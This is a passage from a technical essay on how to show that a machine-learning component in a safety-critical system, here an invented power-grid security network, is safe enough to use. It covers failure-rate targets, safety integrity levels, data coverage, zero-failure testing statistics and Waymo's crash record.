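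Much of the earlier progress in steamboat boiler safety came without theory. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Crews knew that low water and explosions went together, but not why. An independent pump that kept the water flowing came into wide use shortly before 1852. This is good evidence for the argument, but the fix depended on the failure being frequent and recognisable. Crews could also apply what they learned from one boiler to the next, whereas retraining a neural network changes all its parameters together, so fixing one fault may introduce another.

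Some lessons came from experiments rather than passengers' deaths. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, partly funded by the federal government, blew up test boilers. The team disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler could split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Few people on the rivers heard about this because the separate edition of the report ran to only 500 copies. In 1849 the government issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the study. Langlois and colleagues suggest that such research may have done more for safety than regulation did.

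The quarry is a better model for a grid operator than the river, because engineers can provoke failures in a simulator without hurting anyone. The National Academies likewise want manufacturers of safety-critical machine learning systems to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, instead of leaving investigators to work it out after accidents.

### Better than the method it replaces

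An operator that rejects the network still takes a risk, because it must keep using the existing fast approximation, which also makes mistakes. If the network makes fewer mistakes, the argument goes, then insisting on an explanation before using it leaves the grid less safe. This is probably the most persuasive of the arguments for a working engineer, but it assumes that fewer mistakes mean less harm.

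Suppose the grid passes through 1,050 insecure states in a year, 1,000 of them in ordinary weather and 50 in storms. These are the misses for each method:

| | Ordinary weather (1,000 states) | Storms (50 states) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old approximation | 40 (4%) | 2 (4%) | 42 |
| Network | 10 (1%) | 20 (40%) | 30 |

The network has fewer misses in total, 30 against the old method's 42. But suppose that a line is 20 times as likely to fail in a storm. If each storm miss counts as 20 ordinary ones, the old method scores 80 and the network 410, so the network is about five times as dangerous. It would still look better on the overall miss rate alone. This pattern is quite possible because storms are rare in training data. It is also easy to find if someone reports the storm results separately, since the network misses 20 of the 50 storm cases and the old method misses two.

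The comparison should also cover whatever is lost with the old method. When the designers of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine introduced computer control, they left out the usual hardware interlocks because they believed software checks made them unnecessary. Leveson recounts that the machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal, and that the company eventually put hardware safety devices back. A control room's slower routine may also contain safeguards that nobody has written down. For instance, an engineer who sets up a study by hand may notice that the data still list a line as in service when it is out for repair.

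Engineers can compare the two methods most fairly by running both on the same states and using the full calculation to settle every disagreement. They also need to run the full calculation on a random sample of the states that both methods classify as secure, in case both miss the same insecure states.

### A person makes the decision

Another defence is that the network only advises a competent person, who makes the decision and takes responsibility for it, so an error by the network cannot do harm on its own. The National Academies note that medical imaging commonly works this way, with a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. They call the approach generally inconsistent with safety-critical practice, in which developers should demonstrate compliance before deployment, without counting on a person to step in.

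The defence fails in the invented example, where a "secure" verdict gives staff no reason to step in and they cannot check every one. If the full calculation takes 20 minutes, checking a day's verdicts would take 96 hours of computing. The network in effect makes the decision, whatever its official role. Control-room trials would be needed to find out how often staff overrule such advice. The role can also change after approval, as when Swissgrid turned a recommendation tool into an autopilot.

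Human review is a sound defence when the reviewer has enough time and independent information. For example, when a model is used to suggest which transformers to inspect next month, an engineer has weeks to check other records and disagree with the suggestions.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not have to choose between accuracy and understanding in most high-stakes decisions. She recommended interpretable models, such as short lists of rules, that a person can follow from input to output. She argued that a carefully built simple model often performs about as well as a complicated one when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. Grid readings are measurements of this kind, but there are thousands of them and they interact, so an operator can only find out whether Rudin's claim holds for its own problem by trying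 a simple model.

Rudin also objected to keeping the black box and adding an explanation, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. According to HealthExec, Boris Babic and colleagues similarly distinguish the readable function that explainable AI fits to a black box's outputs from the black box itself, which still makes the decisions. If a readable function agreed with the grid network 95% of the time, it would disagree on 5,256 verdicts a year, and staff would then be reading reasons for a verdict the network had not given.

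A medical example makes the best case for readable models. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide who could go without intensive care would have endangered them. A held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model in which doctors could see the rule and correct it. Because grid staff have always relieved overloaded lines in time, a model trained on real operating history could likewise learn that overloads are harmless.

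Readability is a defence only if an expert recognises the bad rule, which is easier when the rule is about asthma than when it combines 300 voltages. A readable rule can also fail in new conditions, as the linear screening formula in Manoharan's study did.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations added afterwards can improve users' working understanding of a model and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. That may well be true, but it concerns how people use the model on the cases they see.

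Explanation tools are much better at revealing reasons to doubt that a model will generalise than at providing reasons to expect that it will. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around a single prediction. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing and headache as evidence for and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. If such a tool showed that the grid's neural network relied heavily on the time of day, engineers would have good reason to expect trouble once solar panels changed the daily pattern of demand. Finding that the network relied on line loadings would show only that it had used a sensible input for that prediction.

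### Assurance that does not rest on the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would treat learned components as "untrusted black boxes", check them from outside while they run, and focus assurance on the whole system. They would not trust a learned component because of its good record. They argue that testing is not enough for a dependable system, because engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. Nobody knows this about a trained network.

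They concede that the outside check may itself need machine learning, for instance when the task is to recognise objects in a camera image. The problem then becomes finding evidence that the check works, but evidence about the original network still matters. If the network makes 30 dangerous errors a year and the check catches nine in ten, three get through. If unfamiliar conditions triple the network's errors, nine get through, even if the check still catches nine in ten.

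Even so, their argument is the better default for any function whose failure could black out a city, because the operator still has some protection if they are wrong about the network. The other arguments can justify using the network within such a system if the operator produces the evidence those arguments require.

| Argument | Evidence the operator must produce |
|---|---|
| The network has a reliable record | Results for each kind of condition, and reasons to think that future conditions will resemble them |
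| Medicine uses unexplained drugs | A controlled comparison for a stated use, routine recalculation of a sample of "secure" verdicts, and a way to withdraw the network quickly |
| Engines came before their theory | Failures provoked in simulation, a log of errors and near misses, and tests after each retraining to show that old faults have not returned |
| It beats the method it replaces | Both methods' results on the same states, weighted by consequences, with rare conditions shown separately, and a list of the safeguards that would disappear |
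| It only advises | Proof that staff have the time and independent information to disagree, and trials in which they catch planted errors |
| No readable model is good enough | A serious attempt to build one, and the measured difference in performance |
| Something else will catch its errors | The checker's own miss rate, including in the conditions where the network does worst |

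## Setting the operating conditions and the tolerable failure rate

Before the transmission operator can collect any of this evidence, it has to decide how often the neural network may be wrong and in which conditions it has to be right. Safety engineers start from the harm and work back to the component, so they set the network's required accuracy late in the process.

### From the harm back to the model

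In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) uses the example of a lorry on a motorway to show the order of the steps. The first step is to divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the left. The lorry might then hit the car, be hit from behind or from the side, or leave the road, and people could die. Dietterich puts the acceptable risk of death at one in 100 million hours. That figure leads to a minimum following distance and to requirements for the brakes, the steering, the controller's response time and the system that recognises other vehicles. The requirements depend on one another, since a lorry that keeps a longer distance doesn't need to recognise other vehicles as quickly.

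For the grid network, the harm is a blackout that spreads out of control. To find out how a wrong output might cause one, engineers could use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop method from the process industry. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains that specialists go through a plant section by section and apply guidewords such as "no", "late" and "reverse" to each flow. The method also works for flows of data. Applied to the network's verdicts, it might give:

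- No: the screen is blank, so staff notice and run the slow calculation.
- Late: the 14:05 verdict is still on the screen at 14:20, after a line has gone out for repair.
- Part of: the verdict covers the loss of any line but not the loss of a transformer.
- Reverse: the network reports "secure" for an insecure state.

A held-out test would measure only the last of these. The 14:05 verdict was correct when the network gave it, so a test would score it as correct.

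### A tolerable rate and the network's share

Somebody then has to set the tolerable failure rate, which Lundteigen observes is difficult because any figure implies that some harm is acceptable. The offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as a platform's escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years, and typically allows each individual cause a tenth of that frequency. Under the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a company that meets the limit must still reduce any risk that isn't negligible, until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

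Suppose the grid operator tolerates one blackout in 10,000 years that starts with a wrong "secure" verdict. For that to happen, the network must miss an insecure state, a critical line must fail before anyone notices, and the automatic protection, which disconnects some customers to save the rest, must fail to stop the spread. If the chance of the line failure is 1 in 100 and the chance of the protection failing is 1 in 10, the allocation is

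0.1 misses a year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.0001 blackouts a year

The network may therefore miss one insecure state in ten years. The calculation excludes control-room staff because a "secure" verdict gives them no reason to act.

Process engineers do the same calculation in a layers of protection analysis (LOPA). In one of Lundteigen's examples, pressure builds up in a tank once a year and the risk has to fall by a factor of 1,000. An electronic shutdown that fails one time in 100 and a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten together achieve this only if they fail independently.

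Storms undermine that assumption on a grid because they make both misses and line failures more likely. If a line is 20 times as likely to fail in a storm, as in the earlier comparison with the old approximation, the chance that it fails during a miss rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. The same target then allows only one miss in 200 years.

### Safety integrity levels

Many industries express targets for tolerable failure as safety integrity levels (SILs), which come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Each level covers a range of failure targets, and the ranges depend on how often the system has to act.

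| Level | Needed less than once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as years between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

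The grid network gives a verdict every five minutes, so the hourly rates apply. One dangerous miss in ten years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, slightly too high even for SIL 1. The same target is about one in a million per verdict, and someone could easily compare that with the first column of figures by mistake and conclude that it is better than SIL 4 requires.

A level also determines how rigorous engineers' development methods must be. Engineers can measure how quickly hardware wears out, but a software fault causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Software therefore meets a level through the methods used to develop it rather than a measured failure rate, and higher levels require more rigorous methods. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that many of these methods, including static analysis (examining code without running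 it), do not transfer to machine learning models.

Aviation has a similar division, with numerical targets for hardware and "development assurance levels" for software. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA says it will not at first accept learned components at the two highest levels, A and B.

IEC 61508 followed a similar dispute. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers did not want them in safety systems, because relays were easier to understand and software faults could stay hidden for years. The standard's first edition, in 1998, set out how to use them. That precedent is encouraging, but programmable controllers have written logic that engineers can review, which machine learning models lack.

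In a LOPA, an ordinary control system gets credit for reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, because claiming more would mean claiming a safety integrity level. The same cap seems sensible for a neural network. If the network is credited with catching nine in ten of the 1,051 insecure states a year, it is assumed to miss about 105, roughly 1,000 times the allowance. Other safeguards would have to provide the remaining thousandfold reduction. Alternatively, the operator could use the network where misses matter less, such as in deciding which states the full calculation examines first.

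### Why accuracy does not measure safety

The network gives 1,051,200 verdicts in ten years, so one dangerous miss in that time is a rate of about one in a million. This target does not count false alarms. A network with 99.9% accuracy makes about 105 errors a year, a thousand times the target rate, but it is not necessarily a thousand times too unreliable because those errors include false alarms.

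If all 105 errors are false alarms, the network misses no insecure states, but if all are misses, it misses one in ten. The operator therefore needs to know the miss rate among insecure states, which the target limits to about one in 10,500.

Even a miss does not always endanger the grid. The operator also needs to know how large the overload would be, since a line can usually carry a small excess for some minutes while staff respond. The risk also depends on how long the misjudgement lasts, how likely the critical line is to fail in that time, and which protection would then act. The target must define what counts as one miss, since a dozen wrong verdicts in an hour may amount to only one period of danger.

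*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a model's performance target from a safety objective, and the target is surprisingly low. Its example is a system that uses a neural network to detect "no entry" signs in camera images and warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches one. Pilots watch for the signs too, so a failed warning counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows minor failures up to once in 1,000 flight hours. The assessment divides this allowance among the system's parts, which lets the learned component miss a sign in one taxi operation in 5,000.

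The component has twelve images in which to find the sign, and it confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails only when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses 10% of images at random, the chance of this is

Σ C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12, ≈ 0.00005

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. The result is one failure in 20,000, well within the limit. The limit would allow the network to miss up to about 12.4% of images, but Pai requires it to find the sign in at least 90%, to leave a margin. An accuracy of 90% may therefore be good enough for this warning, even though 99.9% may be far too low for the grid.

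The calculation assumes that the network's misses are independent, but Pai accepts that they are not, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. Suppose low sun blinds the camera on 1% of approaches, so the network misses the sign in all twelve images. On the other approaches, suppose it finds the sign in 91% of images. Overall it still finds the sign in 90% of images and passes, but the warning fails on at least one approach in 100, which is fifty times the limit.

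Pai answers that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the component on realistic image sequences, including against the limit of one in 5,000. That is fair, but it makes the 90% figure a design target rather than evidence of safety.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, had proposed a general version of this link. They would take an upper bound on a model's error rate, carry it through the hazard analysis, and compare the result with the tolerable rate of the hazard. The obstacle is that the bounds are too large. A held-out test on 10,000 cases leaves a margin of 1.4 percentage points, or 14,000 errors per million cases, while the grid network is allowed only one. EASA adds that such bounds describe average error, so applicants should also look for parts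 of the operating domain where the model does worse.

### Writing down the operating domain

A failure rate is meaningful only for a stated mix of conditions. For example, Pai's miss rate stays constant only while the mix of images does.

EASA asks applicants to describe the operating domain as a set of parameters with ranges, and to have it reviewed by experts on both the model and the system around it. A grid operator could start with a table of demand, wind and solar output, imports, temperature and lines out of service. Some ranges depend on other parameters, such as time of day. Solar output can vary widely at noon but must be zero at midnight. The table should also cover sensor conditions, such as blur from a vibrating camera or, on a grid, the age of the voltage readings. An entry such as "normal weather" needs a definition before anyone can check the data against it.

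The model's operating domain may be narrower than the system's. If the model is meant for at most two lines out of service and the control room sometimes has four out, a fallback has to handle the cases with more than two.

EASA does not specify what form the description should take. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), a paper on meeting EASA's future rules, points out that developers have no guidance on the format or method to use.

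### Checking the data against the domain

EASA wants the data to be complete, covering the whole operating domain, and representative, with conditions appearing about as often as they will in use. These aims conflict. A condition that lasts one hour a year accounts for 12 of the year's 105,120 grid states, so a representative sample of 10,000 would contain about one example. To train and test the network on that condition, the operator needs many more. But once it has added them, the average error on the enlarged dataset no longer estimates the error rate in service.

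Statistical tests can compare how often each value of a parameter occurs in the data and in use. EASA recommends them for simple parameters such as time of day, but warns that they may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. Even with simple parameters, the tests can mislead if each parameter is tested separately. A dataset might match the real grid on demand and on wind but contain no windless evenings at peak demand.

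To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into bins and counting the examples in each cell, meaning each combination of bins. Ten parameters with five bins each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, cells. A million simulated states would leave at least 8.7 million of them empty. The real grid, at one state every five minutes, would need 93 years to visit every cell, even if it never repeated one.

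Some empty cells don't matter because the combination is impossible, such as full solar output at midnight. A full cell may still be a problem if the boundary between secure and insecure states runs through it. The operator could instead cover every pair of bins, which takes only 1,125 combinations, but might miss a failure that occurs only when three unusual conditions coincide.

Dietterich proposes instead to choose the data by scenario and by risk. Gathering as much data as possible does not guarantee good coverage of the operating domain. If the system spends most of its time in a poorly covered region, its error can be arbitrarily large.

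The National Academies describe how to plan data collection. Designers list the scenarios, set an accuracy target for each based on the harm an error could do, and train on small samples to see how quickly accuracy improves with more data. They use that rate of improvement to estimate how much data to collect. A separate team specifies and collects the test data. This process prevents training from raising accuracy on common cases by lowering it on rare ones, which tends to happen when the only goal is a low average error.

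Simulation can focus data collection on dangerous situations. Dietterich cites AdvSim, a program that alters the movements of other vehicles in recorded traffic to make a self-driving system perform as badly as possible. The altered scenes raised collisions by 376%. After retraining with them, the system still collided in 17.7% of such cases, so one round of extra data was not enough.

Data chosen this way exaggerate the risk, so engineers have to weight each simulated case by its real-world probability. In a runway-detection example that Dietterich takes from Robert Moss and colleagues, the detector failed in 57.2% of the samples chosen by a guided search, compared with 0.6% of random samples. After weighting, the estimated probability of failure was 0.58%, in line with random sampling. The accuracy of the weights depends on how well the operator knows the frequency of each condition, and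 this knowledge is poorest for rare conditions.

Counting cells or scenarios cannot reveal a parameter that nobody listed. Suppose the simulator assumes that rooftop solar panels stay connected when the voltage dips, but a new panel model disconnects. All 9,765,625 cells could be full, and every example would still be wrong about those panels. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) describes engineered systems in general as robust to known hazards but vulnerable to new kinds of failure.

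The operator can add parameters to the list by consulting field engineers and other operators' incident reports, and can have two teams draw up lists independently and compare them. But the National Academies conclude that nobody can check before deployment whether the data vary in every way that matters. The operator should therefore record next to the list the assumption that they do, and reconsider it whenever new kinds of equipment join the grid.

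## How much failure-free testing is enough

The grid network is allowed to miss at most one insecure state in ten years. No test can prove that its miss rate is that low, but a long enough run without a miss makes a higher rate hard to believe. A simple calculation gives the required length, which for the most critical functions is far longer than anyone can wait.

### The zero-failure rule

If a system fails on a fraction p of its trials, independently each time, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers make n large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

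(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes 29,956 trials without a failure. For a system that runs continuously, hours replace trials. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours, the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners, takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. The grid network needs 30 failure-free years, during which it would give about 3.15 million verdicts.

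The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass such a test one time in 20. Many good systems would fail it. A system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

If one failure occurs, testers need 4.74/p trials in total, instead of the 3/p that are enough when there are no failures. Over that many trials, a system whose failure probability is exactly the limit p would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once.

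| Failures seen | Below 1 in 10,000 demands | Below 1 in 10 years (the grid network) | Below 1 in a billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 trials | 30 years | 342,000 years |
| 1 | about 47,400 trials | 47 years | 542,000 years |
| 2 | about 63,000 trials | 63 years | 719,000 years |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. A team that plans for no failures, sees one and then carries on to the second row would accept a borderline system 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

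The testing must also be able to detect failures, which on the grid requires the full calculation. If the operator rechecks a random tenth of the verdicts, it has a 72% chance of catching a miss that lasts an hour, so it needs 42 years of failure-free testing instead of 30.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

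They then asked whether testers could extrapolate using a reliability growth model, which projects how the failure rate falls as a team finds and removes bugs. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bug removals. If the trend held, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

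Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it brings a smaller improvement. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

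They also calculated that somebody with no earlier opinion of the software should, after a period without failure, give it an even chance of running for as long again before it fails. Thirty years without failure on the grid would therefore give only even odds of another 30, which is weaker assurance than "95% confidence" suggests.

The difficulty of testing does not make the targets unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that at one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 "highly recommends" statistical testing at its strictest level, SIL 4, while acknowledging that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way. Even the least strict rate in the SIL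 4 band, one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, would take about 34,000 failure-free years to demonstrate.

### What driverless cars have accumulated

Road transport is the best example of the rule, because thousands of vehicles can collect evidence at once. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on about 96 deaths. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher.

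Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has since come close to the RAND distance, counting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. By September 2026 it was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

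That total does not establish how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in that distance, so even one death involving a Waymo car would raise the required distance to 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small to draw statistical conclusions about deaths and reports them only together with serious injuries.

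For that combined category, it reports 95% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. The percentages imply three crashes where about 58 would be expected. If 58 is right, the true reduction is at least 87%, even allowing for chance in such a small count. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%, or 841 fewer crashes.

The comparison depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the human figures. It uses police-recorded crashes from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also adjusts for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and mixing the two measures would make a robotaxi look almost twice as dangerous as it is. It does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo marks serious cases "unknown"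 if it has not yet obtained a police report. Only three crashes are confirmed, so another three would double the count, though the reduction would still be about 90%.

In an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) read accounts of 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very few miles.

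Teoh and colleagues list several limits. Their judgements were subjective, the human drivers included drunk and distracted ones, and the results may not carry over to new cities. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. They could not calculate rates for other companies, because those companies publish little or no mileage. One of them was Cruise, which had 41 comparable crashes before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023. The good record therefore belongs to one company that chose to publish its mileage, and is only weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

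Critics have objected to the choice of human drivers with whom Waymo is compared. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes replied that a single incident accounts for a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a third to more than four times that of the ride-hail drivers, so the comparison shows very little. Professional drivers are still a reasonable standard for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public data allow a reliable comparison with them.

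It is also hard to decide what to count. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown into a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments over blame but adds some deaths that no driver could have prevented.

Good average performance can also hide a specific fault. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

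Robotaxi companies' main advantage is that they can run many cars at once, so a thousand cars collect a thousand hours of evidence in an hour. A grid operator cannot do the same because it has only one grid.

### Verdicts five minutes apart

The rule 3/p assumes independent trials. Recording the grid every ten seconds would give the operator 3.15 million states in one year, as many as the network would judge in 30 years of normal use. But those states would cover only one summer and one winter, and most would be nearly identical to the one before.

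Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe such dependence with two unknowns. X is the chance that a test fails, and Λ is the chance that it fails when the previous test did. If only the previous test matters, a clean run has to last about

3 / [X(1 − Λ)] tests

If a run of misses lasts twelve verdicts on average, Λ is 11/12 and the operator needs twelve times as many verdicts. Demonstrating a limit of one wrong verdict in ten years would then take 360 failure-free years. The operator can avoid this increase by setting the limit in periods of danger instead of verdicts. Demonstrating a limit of one such period in ten years still takes 30 failure-free years, however many verdicts each period contains.

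### Starting from a prior belief

Assessors always know something about a network before they approve it. Bayesian inference lets them express this knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But when a test produces no failures, the updated estimate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and few assessors can defend a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that convenient assumptions about the shape can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning".

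Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method finds the least favourable prior that agrees with it. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the network's miss rate is at most ε a year, and the tolerable rate is a higher figure, p. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After t years without a miss, the confidence that the rate is tolerable is then at least

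θ·exp(−εt) / [θ·exp(−εt) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pt)]

For the grid, p is 0.1 misses a year. Let ε be 0.01, or one miss in 100 years. The clean running time needed for 95% confidence depends on θ:

| Confidence before testing that the network misses at most one state in 100 years | Clean years needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 90% | 8 |
| 95% | 0 |

At 90%, the method saves 22 years, but the result depends mostly on the assessor's belief. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that shows how hard such a belief is to justify. If a team's last n products all met a target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. Here, the team would need eight earlier networks known to miss no more than one state in 100 years, and each of those would have needed 300 years without a failure to show that it met this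 target.

For conventional software, assessors sometimes start from the possibility that a program has no faults. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that this can work for machine learning, because failures are too easy to find.

Earlier versions of the method handled only tests without failures, and the 2020 paper extends it to tests with a few. In the grid example, though, a single miss could leave no confidence at all, because the least favourable prior could put the assessor's 90% at a miss rate of zero, which the miss would refute. To avoid this, the assessor would have to set a lower limit on the rate, such as one miss in 1,000 years. With that limit, one miss raises the testing needed from 8 years without a miss to 54 years in total, more than the 47 that the ordinary rule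 requires.

### Faster tests in simulation

Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their argument. If a system receives inputs slowly in service but can be run quickly in testing, testers may be able to demonstrate even a very low failure rate. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. The grid network is a much better candidate because it receives only one input every five minutes.

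Butler and Finelli add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, as it does here. If the full calculation takes 20 minutes, checking 3.15 million simulated states takes 120 years of computing, or about 44 days on 1,000 computers. A large operator could afford that, but the result would hold only for the simulator.

Testers can use far fewer simulated states with importance sampling, which oversamples dangerous conditions and weights the results to compensate. Suppose the network's misses all occur when a storm coincides with peak demand and two lines out of service. That combination occurs in one state in 100,000, and the network misses a tenth of such states, so its overall miss rate is one in a million. Measuring that rate to within about 20% with random sampling would take about 100 million states. If half the simulated states have the combination, 2,000 are enough.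 About 100 of them will be misses, each with a weight of 1/50,000, and dividing their total weight by 2,000 gives an estimate of one in a million.

This saving depends on knowing where the misses are. The other 1,000 simulated states cover all ordinary conditions, and finding no misses among them rules out only miss rates above 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the target.

Waymo has used a different shortcut. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to assess from the software's record on real roads. But the test includes only situations in which people made fatal mistakes, so it is unlikely to reveal mistakes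 peculiar to the software.

### Near misses

Testers can also count a less serious error that is more common than the failure they fear. On the grid, that might be a wrong "secure" verdict where the overload would have been too small to matter. If ten of these small misses occurred for every dangerous one, a target of one dangerous miss in ten years would correspond to one small miss a year, and three years without a small miss would be enough.

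The ratio of ten is the weak point, because the operator can measure it only by observing dangerous misses. A ratio borrowed from another system may be wrong. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three, so the borrowed ratio overestimated the risk. The Hunter College report claims the opposite, with fewer injury crashes overall but more of the worst ones. If so, counting minor crashes would have made the system look safer than it was.

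Near misses are more dependable as warnings. A sudden rise in small misses is a good reason to investigate, whatever the ratio.

### After retraining

All these figures apply to one fixed network. If the operator retrains it every year, each version can accumulate at most one year without a miss. A year without a miss rules out only rates above three misses a year, which is 30 times the limit.

Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be, so confidence has to come from running the changed program.

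Waymo pools the mileage of all its software releases. It argues that splitting the data would leave too little for statistical analysis and that recent releases account for most of the miles. It also assesses each new release separately before use. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it does not show that the next release is safe.

A correction can also fail to fix the fault. After Waymo robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, the company finished installing new software in November 2025. A year later the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the company's injury statistics would not have revealed the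 problem.

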